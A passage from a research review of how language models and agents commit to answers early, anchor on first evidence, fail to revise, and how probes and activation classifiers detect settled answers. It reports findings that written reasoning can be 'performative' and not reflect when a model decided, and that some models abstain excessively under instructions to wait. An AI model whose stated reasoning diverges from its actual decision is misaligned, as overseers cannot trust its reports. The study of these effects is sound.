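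Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have answered many of the cases that it left open. Counting every case, it was right about 89% of the time with the question last and 73% with the question first. The instruction to wait until the evidence is sufficient seems to have led it never to answer those cases. Defenders of withholding judgment rarely mention this drawback, and a team that checks only the answers the agent gives could easily miss it.

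Abstention also complicates the claim that waiting improves first answers. In nine-turn cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average, and its first answers were only 6.4 points less accurate than its answers to whole cases. GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7, and its first answers were 15.7 points less accurate. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 left 22% of these cases unanswered, while GPT-5-mini left 1.6%. If a model skips the cases it finds hardest, its first answers will look better regardless of how long it waited.

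Fang and colleagues report that moving the question to the end improves accuracy at the first answer by up to 62.6 points, but this headline result from the benchmark also needs careful interpretation. The figure matches Med42-v2-70B on one set of skin cases, where its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 91.9%. Before the question was moved, this model nearly always answered without seeing any evidence, so the gain largely reflects the difference between guessing and making a diagnosis from the evidence.

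#### Laboratory results as a lure

Some evidence makes a model answer sooner. In the 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results, Fang and colleagues moved those results to turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the turn the results arrived in 75% of cases when that was turn 2, 13.9% when it was turn 5, and 8.3% when it was turn 10. When the results came at turn 2, the rate was 88% for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5% for the rest.

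Part of this contrast arises because the model has usually answered by turn 10, so few first answers remain. Answering after a decisive test is also reasonable when the test can identify the disease. Early answers are more worrying for other diseases, where the results look authoritative but are less conclusive. The release record in the outage folder could have the same effect, because it is a precise, official document that arrives first and appears to explain everything.

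The position of the results clearly affected when GPT-5-mini answered, but barely affected how often its first answer was right, which was 76.8% of the time with early results, 77.6% with results in the middle and 77.1% with late ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answers were least accurate when the results came late. Fang and colleagues warn that premature commitment can lower accuracy by up to 23.3 points, and they advise holding back evidence that tempts a model to answer early. That figure appears to be the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's first answer (69.1%) and its question-last answer (92.4%) when the results came late. This is a good reason to keep reading after a first answer, but it gives little support for rearranging the evidence.

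Putting the question last is also impractical in most agent work. An agent can't search for the cause of an outage, for example, without knowing there was one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe withholding the question as a tool for analysis, not a realistic way to use a model.

#### Getting lost in a conversation

Fang and colleagues build on *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), by Philippe Laban, Hiroaki Hayashi, Yingbo Zhou and Jennifer Neville. Fang and colleagues say it traces much of the drop in performance over several turns to early assumptions, after which models become less reliable as more information arrives. They add that the failures often come less from the length of the text than from losing earlier constraints or failing to reconcile instructions from different turns.

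MINT helps to separate these causes. When the question comes last, the evidence still arrives in pieces, but the model isn't asked for an answer until it has all of them. Med42-v2-70B scored 86.3% with the whole case at once, 79.0% with the pieces and the question last, and 68.3% with the question first. It lost about 7 points when the case was split and about 11 more when it could answer early. GPT-5-mini lost half a point from splitting and a fifth of a point from early answering. Laban and colleagues' finding supports giving a model everything before it judges, but MINT suggests that the benefit is small for a model that revises well, at least when it only has to pick from a list and doesn't have to undo a long report or a program written around its first assumption.

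### Failing to revise

Revising a view is harder in some tasks than in others, even for the same model. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with made-up words, so that models could not rely on what they already knew. In a test of this kind, the rules might state that Kitylus normally hum and that a certain object is a Kitylu. The model should conclude that the object hums, then withdraw that conclusion if it learns that this Kitylu is an exception. Software works out the correct answer at each turn.

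Sadhu and colleagues ran 900 conversations with nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models had to answer yes, no or unknown after each new fact. When a model had just answered yes, the researchers compared its accuracy after a new fact that supported this answer with its accuracy after one that defeated it. On general rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% of the time after defeating ones. The gap for Qwen3-32B was 67 points.

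This is an extreme case of the clinging that the jury committee feared, but we can't tell whether the earlier answer caused it. The models answered at every turn in every conversation, so there is no comparison with a model that saw the same facts and answered only at the end. GPT-5.1 might have missed the exception even without answering earlier.

The models sometimes understood a new fact but still failed to revise their answer correctly. They also had to mark whether each fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly marked 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, yet changed its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as a failure to act on what the model knew. A more charitable reading is that the model took "weakened" to mean less certain but still probably true. That is a mistake under the test's rules, but it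 often wouldn't be in ordinary investigations.

The same GPT-5-mini corrected most of its wrong diagnoses in MINT and showed almost no gap in DERELAB's other main task, which concerns properties that members inherit from their category. Failing to revise an early answer therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model. Wrong diagnoses may be easier to revise because another diagnosis fits the new facts better, whereas an exception to a rule only removes support for the old answer. If so, that would be another reason for an agent to include in its notes a specific explanation other than the release.

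Extended reasoning shrank Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions from 67 points to less than one. In conversations where the correct answer changed, the model kept its initial answer 48% of the time without reasoning and about 3% with it. This is only one model, but agents usually run with reasoning switched on, so GPT-5.1's 3.5% may be a poor guide to how they behave. The result favours provisional judgment with reasoning between documents over asking a model for a quick verdict after each one.

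How a team asks for the interim judgment also matters. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the new fact's effect before asking for the answer, Qwen3-32B's gap without reasoning grew from 67 to 82 points. Gemma-4-31B correctly marked defeating facts as weakening 97% of the time in the original order and 26% in the reversed order. A template that makes an agent fill in "supports or contradicts" before restating its conclusion could therefore backfire.

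Asking a model for reasons carries a similar risk. *Ask WhAI* (2025) examines the beliefs of models that play medical specialists. When a model had to make a diagnosis and then justify believing in a specific one, it seemed to look for coherence and moved from caution towards belief. This is an interpretation of a model's replies, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with GPT-5.2 becoming more sensitive to order when it had to be ready to justify its rating.

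### An opening that steers the questions

In the experiments so far, every model eventually received all the evidence. An agent that chooses its own reading can be misled in another way, because its first impression affects what it looks for. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied this with models that interview a simulated patient who has one to four conditions. The model sees a few opening findings and a list of possible conditions, and can ask up to 20 questions before naming every condition it thinks the patient has.

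None of six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, found the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. They did better when they received the full record at the start, but their scores stayed low. GPT-5.6 rose from 8% to 11% on one collection of cases and from 8% to 21% on the other. The records did contain the answer, since a simple statistical method recovered at least 79% of the sets in the first collection.

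To isolate the effect of the opening, Kesmen and colleagues designed patients with two equally severe conditions and ran each interview twice, opening with findings from a different condition each time. GPT-5.6 found the condition presented first about twice as often as the other. The patients were the same in both versions, so the opening must have made the difference. Most commonly, the model named the first condition and missed the second, even though its instructions were not to stop at one.

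The model hadn't stated a diagnosis before these interviews ended. A rule against stating a view early would therefore not have prevented the anchoring.

More questions didn't help much either. Kesmen and colleagues made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions until it reached 20. After each turn, they had it list its current diagnoses in a separate copy of the conversation, so that these answers could not affect the interview. By the end, the model had found an average of 1.9 conditions in patients who had four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. In MINT, reading further let the stronger models correct themselves, but there the next piece of evidence did not depend on what the model suspected.

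Another test compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a fixed procedure that always asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. GPT-5.6 asked more questions and learned less from each. It still fell short when given the evidence the tree had collected, so its failure came partly from poor questions and partly from how it interpreted the evidence it had.

CLIMB is a harsher test than the outage in one respect, because the first condition the models settled on was real and their mistake was to miss another. If the release was harmless, an agent that blamed it would be entirely wrong, and might notice contrary evidence more easily. But an outage can also have two causes, such as a failing server and a release that makes the failure worse, and an agent that confirms the first might never look for the second.

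These results support opening every file in a folder of eight documents, but they weaken the case for simply letting the agent search longer in a large collection. An early clue that pointed beyond the first condition did help a little. GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of interviews when the opening included two symptoms that both conditions shared, compared with 37% when those two symptoms belonged only to the first. The share of interviews in which it named both conditions rose from 27% to 32%.

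## When models settle on an answer internally

In Kesmen and colleagues' patient interviews, the first findings steered GPT-5.6 towards one condition before it stated a diagnosis. A model can therefore lean towards an answer without writing it down, so researchers need other ways to tell when it settles. Several teams report that models settle well before they finish reasoning. If agents also settle well before they finish reading documents, an instruction to withhold judgment might change only what they write.

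In most of these experiments, the model already has everything it needs in its prompt, so if it settles early, it has at worst stopped thinking too soon. But an agent partway through the outage folder may not have opened the server log yet, so it may settle without the evidence that should decide the question.

### Three ways to detect a settled answer

The simplest method is the forced-answer probe. A researcher copies a model's run, cuts off the copy's reasoning at some point, demands an immediate answer and records the reply. The original run continues unaffected. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the leading answer changes as the model reasons. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a similar procedure for agents that use tools, in which the researcher copies the history at each decision point, adds one question and discards the reply.

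A forced answer shows which way the model leans at that moment, but the model must give one even if it has barely started on the question. The reply can also depend on how the researcher words the demand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more exact method in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*. At each point in a short response, they calculated the probability that a small Qwen model would continue with "yes" and the probability that it would continue with "no". They counted the model as committed once its eventual answer led by odds of about 7.4 to 1 and stayed ahead until the answer appeared. On questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, this happened an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared. The measurement is exact only for the answer words the researchers chose, and it tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.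 On one task, the model settled on eight wrong answers in the same way.

The same paper warns that if a model always picks the most probable next token, restarting it halfway through a response reproduces the original ending. Getting the same answer is therefore no evidence that the model had settled on it by that point.

A second method uses the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers record activations from many runs, without interrupting the model, and train a small classifier to predict which answer it will eventually give. A correct prediction shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model is using that information or has ruled out the alternatives. If a question is easy, the final answer is easy to predict anyway. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the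 activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes finding the signal for a decision to call a tool, then suppressing or injecting it to see how the later reasoning changes.

The third method, used by Mehta and Datta, compares activations (also called hidden states) across several runs of the same question. It can't show a single run changing its answer, and the activations may be similar only because the runs have read the same text.

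A researcher following a single run can usually tell when the model settled on an answer only in hindsight, by finding the last time the answer changed. Every run whose answer changes has a last change, even if the model picks its answers at random, so finding one doesn't show that the answer could no longer have changed.

### Early settling over a fixed text

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced-answer probes and classifiers with a second language model that read the reasoning and reported whether the reasoning had reached an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps.

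On the recall questions, the probes and classifiers could usually predict the final answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the second model could. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the classifier gave one option a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. That probability hardly changed while DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On the science problems, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed to the answer.

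Boppana and colleagues call the redundant text "performative", but they don't think all second thoughts are. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the classifier's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer started at 90% or more and never fell below that. Reconsiderations, reversals and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. Frequent second thoughts are therefore some sign of real uncertainty. However, they found no consistent link between the timing of a written second thought and a shift in the classifier's reading, so a supervisor can't use the word "wait" to find where the model changed its answer.

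Larger models settled earlier on the recall questions. For the smallest model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 1.5 billion parameters, the classifier's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. For the full 671-billion-parameter model, its accuracy was high almost from the start. Today's best models are stronger, so they may well settle early on questions that these models had to work through.

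In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer after every sentence of its reasoning. They report that it changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But these figures combine very different tasks. The table shows the percentage of queries in which the forced answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning.

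| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7 | 87.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 74.7 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4 | 9.9 |

In the first row, the tool a model would choose before reasoning was nearly always the one it chose afterwards. That might worry people who build agents, but the choice may have been obvious. It is clear which tool to use for a request about tomorrow's weather, while choosing between a release record and a server log takes more thought. The search-query figures may also overstate stability. Datta and colleagues counted two queries as the same if their text-similarity score was high enough, and "payment errors before release" could score as very similar to "payment errors after release".

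In many of the changes, the model switched to another answer for up to three sentences and then switched back. When the researchers counted only changes that lasted, the average for Qwen3-4B on maths fell from 7.2 per query to 1.6. On harder material, including the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, roughly a third to two-thirds of the reasoning still came after the last change.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied actions instead of answers. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it saw the whole maze and reasoned about which of four directions to take. The researchers interrupted 1,276 of these decisions at a total of 98,310 points and made the agent choose a direction each time.

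The agent's preferred direction stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify the point in the text where the agent committed to a direction, and its preference had stabilized a median of 523 tokens earlier. The agent switched preference six times on average before settling. The probability of the direction it eventually took rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning, not far above the 25% expected by chance, to 92% in the final quarter.

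Researchers disagree about how sudden the change is. Okcu and colleagues describe a gradual change, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a sharp one, often within a single step, after which the probability of the final answer barely moves. It also reports that when this happens depends mainly on the model family and not on task difficulty, which seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues' results. Averaging may explain part of the conflict. If the answer to each hard question changes suddenly but at a different point, the average over many questions will rise smoothly.

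Settling early on an easy question is hardly a fault. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the classifier's confidence reached 95%, the model kept 97% of its performance on the recall questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

### Early answers that are only placeholders

An answer that looks stable partway through a model's reasoning can still be wrong, and the model may still correct it. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested this with two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. They made the models answer at regular intervals and noted when successive answers first agreed. This happened in 679 of 684 runs, and in half of them within the first tenth of the reasoning. When the answers first agreed, they were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% for completed runs.

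In one run, a model answered 37 to ten probes in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. If the model had already settled on 37, the wording of the probe should not have mattered much. But when the researchers probed the same unfinished text with two different wordings, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate overall. Many early answers therefore seem to arise because the probe requires an answer, not because the model has already settled on one.

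Two people also labelled 134 cases in which the probes agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of the cases. In 57% it had not converged on any answer, and in the remaining 19% the agreement came from the probe's format. All the cases came from one model under a tight length limit, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Repeated agreement between probes of one run is weak evidence because each probe covers the same line of reasoning as the last one, plus a few more sentences. Ten probes that agree are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate investigations that reach the same answer.

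These results are compatible with Datta and colleagues' because the two teams measured from different points in a run. Datta and colleagues traced finished runs back to the last change. Mo and colleagues worked forward from the first agreement, which is the only direction available to a supervisor watching a live run. In another of their tests, 736 of 1,500 runs reached agreement on an answer that the model later dropped, and 84% of those runs ended with the right answer.

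Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 stopping rules based on agreement, and none met the limits they had set in advance for accuracy loss and token savings. A rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer, measured at natural breaks in the reasoning, worked much better, saving 28% of the tokens while lowering accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Stopping early can therefore be safe on this kind of problem, but a supervisor needs a better sign than a repeated answer.

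In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found even less early settling. Garcia stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each step of school maths problems and asked for the answer. Of the problems a model eventually got right, it could answer only about 4% correctly after the first step. The smaller model's accuracy was 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the full reasoning. The 4% figure leaves out problems that the model eventually got wrong, so it would miss cases where a model settled immediately on a wrong answer.

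Together, these studies suggest that models often have an answer from the start if they can recall it, but not if they have to work it out. In the outage case, the wrong answer is available first, because a model can apply the familiar idea that new releases cause outages as soon as it reads the release record. To see that the errors began at 13:40, before the release went out at 14:00, it has to compare two documents.

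### Whether a settled answer can still change

Adding text to a run can show whether something could still change the answer, which watching an undisturbed run can't. Okcu and colleagues stopped the maze agent's reasoning at various points, added a sentence asserting that its second-ranked direction was correct, and then forced it to choose.

When the direction the agent would eventually have taken had a probability below 70%, the added sentence always changed the choice. At 95% or more, it still did so in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases overall. Many choices that look settled in hindsight were therefore still open to change. This is only partly reassuring, because the added sentence was a bare assertion with no new information about the maze, and an agent that changes its choice in response to one is open to bad evidence as well as good.

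Changing the activations had much less effect. A classifier-like readout of a short stretch of activations could predict fairly well how decided the agent was. But when the researchers pushed those activations towards a particular direction, the agent chose that direction in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as after a random push of equal size. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision changed the choice to the intended one in 20.8% of cases. So being able to read an answer from a model's activations doesn't show what controls that answer. The researchers tried only certain kinds of edit, and others might work better.

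The agent also made errors that had little to do with settling too early. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway. An agent could similarly note the 13:40 errors correctly and still blame the release.

### Longer reasoning and earlier wrong answers

More reasoning may make early settling worse. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b. They asked it factual questions without access to any sources and recorded where its eventual wrong answer first appeared in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, whose questions require several facts, the figures were 68.2%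 and 26.3%.

These positions are percentages of the reasoning's length, which grew more than eightfold on SimpleQA. If the reasoning is eight times as long, its 17% point comes after about three times as many tokens as the 46% point of the shorter reasoning. The model therefore probably took longer to produce the wrong answer at high effort, and then spent far longer on it afterwards. The two sets of wrong answers also came from different questions. On SimpleQA, 95% of the new errors at high effort were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort.

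The text the model wrote after the wrong answer appeared is more worrying. In one example, it first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this a sign of confirmation bias. They based this on the model's text, which shows that its wording became more certain but not necessarily what happened internally. The model also couldn't look anything up, so it could only go over what it already had, whereas an agent that makes the extra effort to open the server log gets new information.

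### Search agents that converge

Mehta and Datta studied agents that search for evidence, so their experiment is the closest of these to the outage. Their main agent used Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, to answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions often require facts from more than one document. The agent attempted each question ten times, taking up to 25 steps per attempt and one action, such as a search, per step.

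For each question, the researchers compared how similar the runs' hidden states were at a given step with how much the runs' total number of steps varied. Questions with more similar hidden states at step four tended to have runs of more similar length. The correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation between questions. The correlation was absent at the first two steps, appeared at the third, peaked at the fourth and weakened at the fifth.

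Mehta and Datta found that hidden states at step four best predicted how much the runs would vary, but they did not measure when agents settle on an answer. They identified step four by checking 55 combinations of step and model layer. Fewer questions had enough runs left by step five, which makes later steps hard to compare. The best predictor came at step three on a different set of questions and at step five for Phi-3, a smaller model.

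Much of the link seems to come from the evidence the runs had in common. Runs that read similar text tend to have similar hidden states and behave similarly, whether or not the model has settled on anything. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers controlled for the full text, the hidden states no longer predicted the variation. The link was also strong on easy questions (−0.57) and absent on hard ones (−0.02), where early settling would matter most.

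Similarity did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer. Classifiers trained on the hidden states of single runs also failed to predict whether a run would be right. Similarity was related to the path an agent took, but surprisingly, it did not predict whether the ten runs would agree on an answer.

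Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle. After the same first steps, they either told it to commit to a reasoning strategy, gave it filler text of the same length, or added nothing. The table shows the results.

| Added text | Similarity of hidden states | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

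The instruction reduced the variation by 28% compared with filler and by 15% compared with the ordinary agent, but the 15% reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The instruction did not improve accuracy. The filler made the hidden states more similar while the runs became, if anything, more varied, so adding the same text to every run can make the runs appear to converge. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in general, because it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

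Their experiment did not show an agent ignoring a document that should have changed its answer. They suggest replaying the same retrieved documents in every run while letting the reasoning vary, which would separate the effect of the evidence from that of the model's own processing. Until someone does this, the study is evidence that search agents settle into stable patterns early for some questions, but not that they stop responding to evidence.

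### While evidence is still arriving

Suppose a team forces an answer after each of the eight outage documents. With the likelihood ratios used earlier, a perfect reasoner would assign the release a probability of 80% after the first document and between 80% and 89% until it read the log. It would name the release six times in a row and then change its answer. Anyone who stopped probing after the sixth document might conclude that the reasoner had settled after the first, even though the log could still change its answer. A good reasoner's answer should stay stable while it reads documents that barely bear on the question.

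For the same reason, we can't use the 49% figure from the maze to estimate how much of a folder an agent reads before it stops considering new evidence. The maze agent had all the information before it started, so the figure describes how it used its thinking time.

The few studies that reveal evidence gradually suggest that models usually keep updating. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports models' probabilities for a scientific hypothesis as they received one piece of evidence after another. Average confidence in the right verdict clearly rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and subject area, though the averages could hide runs in which confidence never changed. The model that responded most to the evidence also had the worst Brier score, a measure of how far stated probabilities are from what turns out to be true, so larger updates do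 not necessarily make a model more accurate.

Fang and colleagues found that even the answers GPT-5-mini has stated are often not final. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* reports that models that had stopped too early could often identify the right diagnosis once they received enough evidence, but the prompt for this second attempt left out their earlier diagnosis. The result therefore shows that the models could have used the evidence they missed by stopping early, but not that they would have used it with their wrong diagnosis still in the prompt.

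An agent could thus commit prematurely either by stopping reading or by continuing to read without responding to new evidence. The evidence for the first is much stronger. The second probably happens too, as GPT-5.1's failures to withdraw conclusions in Sadhu and colleagues' tests suggest. However, a forced-answer probe can detect it only if the agent has just read something that should have changed its answer.

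### What an instruction to wait could change

These results strengthen the earlier doubts about forbidding an agent even to lean towards an answer. On easy questions, researchers could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer before it wrote anything, and in the maze the preference often became stable hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text. Changing the leaning itself would probably require training.

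What the agent writes is easier to influence, and the maze experiment suggests that the writing matters. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence supporting the agent's current favourite, the average probability of that choice rose from 76% to 99%. If an agent's own notes have a similar effect, writing "the release caused the outage" after reading two documents could turn a moderate leaning into near certainty without any new evidence. A rule against such sentences might help. But the sentence added in the experiment was a flat assertion, and a note that gives a probability and names another possible cause might not have the same effect.

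The wording would need testing, since such instructions can change an agent's behaviour without making it more accurate. Mehta and Datta's instruction to commit made runs more uniform than filler did, but accuracy was about the same. An instruction to keep an open mind might likewise produce more hedging and more varied searches but no better answers.

An instruction can have a larger effect on what the agent reads before it answers. If the instruction makes the agent open the server log, the agent has a reason to stop blaming the release, even if it had leaned towards that explanation since the first document. But the agent might not use what it finds in the log, just as the maze agent walked into a wall it had just reported.

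## Whether agents can tell when they have read enough

The case for stopping early depends on the agent being able to tell when it has read enough. After reading two documents about the outage, for example, it would have to notice that neither gives the time of the first payment error. Experiments suggest that many agents answer long before they have read enough, while others keep querying a source they call useless.

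### Waiting or answering after each observation

The most direct test comes from *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the diagnosis study that marks the point in each case where the evidence becomes sufficient. Its benchmark, MEDEVM, was built from 1,050 published case reports. Each case has ten possible diagnoses and about 26 observations, such as a symptom or a test result, which the model receives one at a time in the report's order. After each observation, the model either waits for the next one or names a diagnosis, which ends the case. If it never answers, it fails the case.

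Three frontier models independently marked the point in each case where the evidence became sufficient, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three agreed. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed a sample of 200 cases and accepted 94% of them by majority vote.

The benchmark scores timing separately from correctness. Let s be 1 if the model has reached the sufficiency point and 0 if it hasn't, and let c be 1 if it answers now and 0 if it waits. Then:

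premature error = c × (1 − s)

delayed error = (1 − c) × s

A lucky guess before the sufficiency point therefore counts as premature, while a wrong answer after it is an error of diagnosis rather than timing. If we treat the server log as the sufficiency point in the outage folder, an agent that blames the release after reading two documents makes a premature error. An agent that reads the log and then opens the eighth document makes a trivial delayed error.

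The table shows when the nine models answered, as a percentage of all cases, with their reasoning modes switched off.

| Model | Before the sufficiency point | At it | After it | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6 | 17.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3 | 37.0 | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7 | 38.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
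| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6 | 45.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 37.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | 43.7 | 6.8 | 33.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 30.9 |

Larger Qwen3 models answered too early less often, except that the 235-billion-parameter version did worse than the 32-billion one. The DeepSeek and Kimi models answered too early even less often, but they left about a third of the cases unanswered. Claude Opus 4.8, which Feng and colleagues tested separately, answered too early in only 11.3% of cases but gave no answer in 59.8%. It was right about 85% of the time when it answered, but its accuracy over all cases was 34.2%.

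The exact rates depend on the set-up. In that separate comparison, Kimi-K2.6 answered early in 49.6% of cases rather than 17.0%. The instructions may also partly explain why models held off answering, because they told models to wait unless the evidence uniquely identified one diagnosis. A cautious model could take that literally and keep waiting, since medical evidence rarely makes a diagnosis certain.

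Lack of knowledge only partly explains the bad timing, because models that had not yet committed to a diagnosis at the sufficiency point gave the right one an average probability of 70% to 86%.

#### Reasoning made the models less patient

When Feng and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode in seven of the models, each answered before the sufficiency point in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's share of premature answers rose from 24.6% to 97.3%, and its accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 13.9%, barely better than picking at random from ten options. Even with two observations of leeway, the share of premature answers stayed above 85%.

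This seems to conflict with Sadhu and colleagues' finding that extended reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's failure to withdraw conclusions. Both results could hold if reasoning helps a model revise its conclusions when it has to keep reading, but also leads it to a premature answer when it is free to stop. Reasoning would then help an agent that must read the whole folder and harm one that chooses when to stop.

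A confidence threshold would be a poor safeguard for these models. Even without reasoning, the seven models' confidence in their leading diagnosis differed from its accuracy by 31 to 78 percentage points on average across all stages of the cases.

#### Shuffling the observations

Feng and colleagues also shuffled the observations that came before the sufficiency point and left the rest in place. This changed between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders.

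Much of this effect seems to come from when the models stopped. Where a model reached the sufficiency point in both orders, it gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities at that point, and the final outcomes differed in at most 20.6% of cases. Some of the effect may also be general instability, since reassigning the letters A to J among the same ten diagnoses changed 9.7% to 28.8% of outcomes. Still, when an agent picks its own stopping point, the order of the evidence can also affect the verdict by changing when the agent stops.

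### Making the models wait

To measure the harm from answering early, Feng and colleagues reran the cases in which a model had answered too soon. This time, software blocked any diagnosis before the sufficiency point and deleted the attempt from the conversation. From that point on, the model could answer or wait.

Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 32.6% to 62.3% on its 371 early cases. The delay turned only 1.9% to 6.2% of the cases from right to wrong or unanswered.

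The gain from forced waiting over the whole benchmark is the share of cases a model answers early multiplied by the gain on those cases. For Kimi-K2.5, that is 15.8% of 33.7 points, or 5.3 points. For Qwen3-8B, it is 99.1% of 45.2 points, or about 45 points. Forced waiting therefore helps much more when a model often answers early. A team could estimate the share and the gain for its own agent from past cases.

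The software released the model at the sufficiency point, which only the annotators knew, so this was not quite a test of reading everything. A live system would have to judge for itself when it had read enough. Feng and colleagues also built a checking system that tries to do this. Still, the sufficiency point came at observation 21.3 out of 25.6 on average, so reading the whole case would have added only about four observations.

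That also means the benchmark favours models that wait. Case reports tend to build up to the test that settles the diagnosis, while the decisive document in a folder of company files might be the third one. The models also no longer had their own wrong diagnoses in the prompt, and those might have held back the weaker models.

### Search agents and a doubtful figure

In MEDEVM, the next observation arrives whatever the model thinks. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, studied agents that run their own searches. Their benchmark, SeekBench, gives each set of search results one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, so the agent's evidence state is 0, 1 or 2. An ideal agent answers in state 2 and keeps searching in the other two. The calibration error measures how far an agent departs from this:

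calibration error = Σ P(state k) × | P(answer given state k) − ideal(k) |

Here ideal(k) is 1 for state 2 and 0 otherwise. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 28,493 runs by versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2024.

| Agent | Answered without ever reaching state 2 | Reached state 2 but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Base model with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
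| Models trained to search | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training nearly halved the unsupported answers but hardly changed the calibration error, partly because the measure counts every turn. Suppose an agent has good results (state 2) on 40% of its turns and answers on 20% of those, and answers on 10% of its other turns. Its error is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38, and 0.32 of that comes from turns on which it kept searching when it already had good results.

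The agents may have been right to continue, because GPT-4.1-mini labeled the evidence by whether it answered the agent's latest search query, not the user's whole question. A search for the time of the release that returned "14:00" would count as good evidence, although the cause of the outage would still be unknown. The 35.3% may therefore be too low for questions that need several facts. Even in state 2, the trained agents' answers were right only 31.6% of the time.

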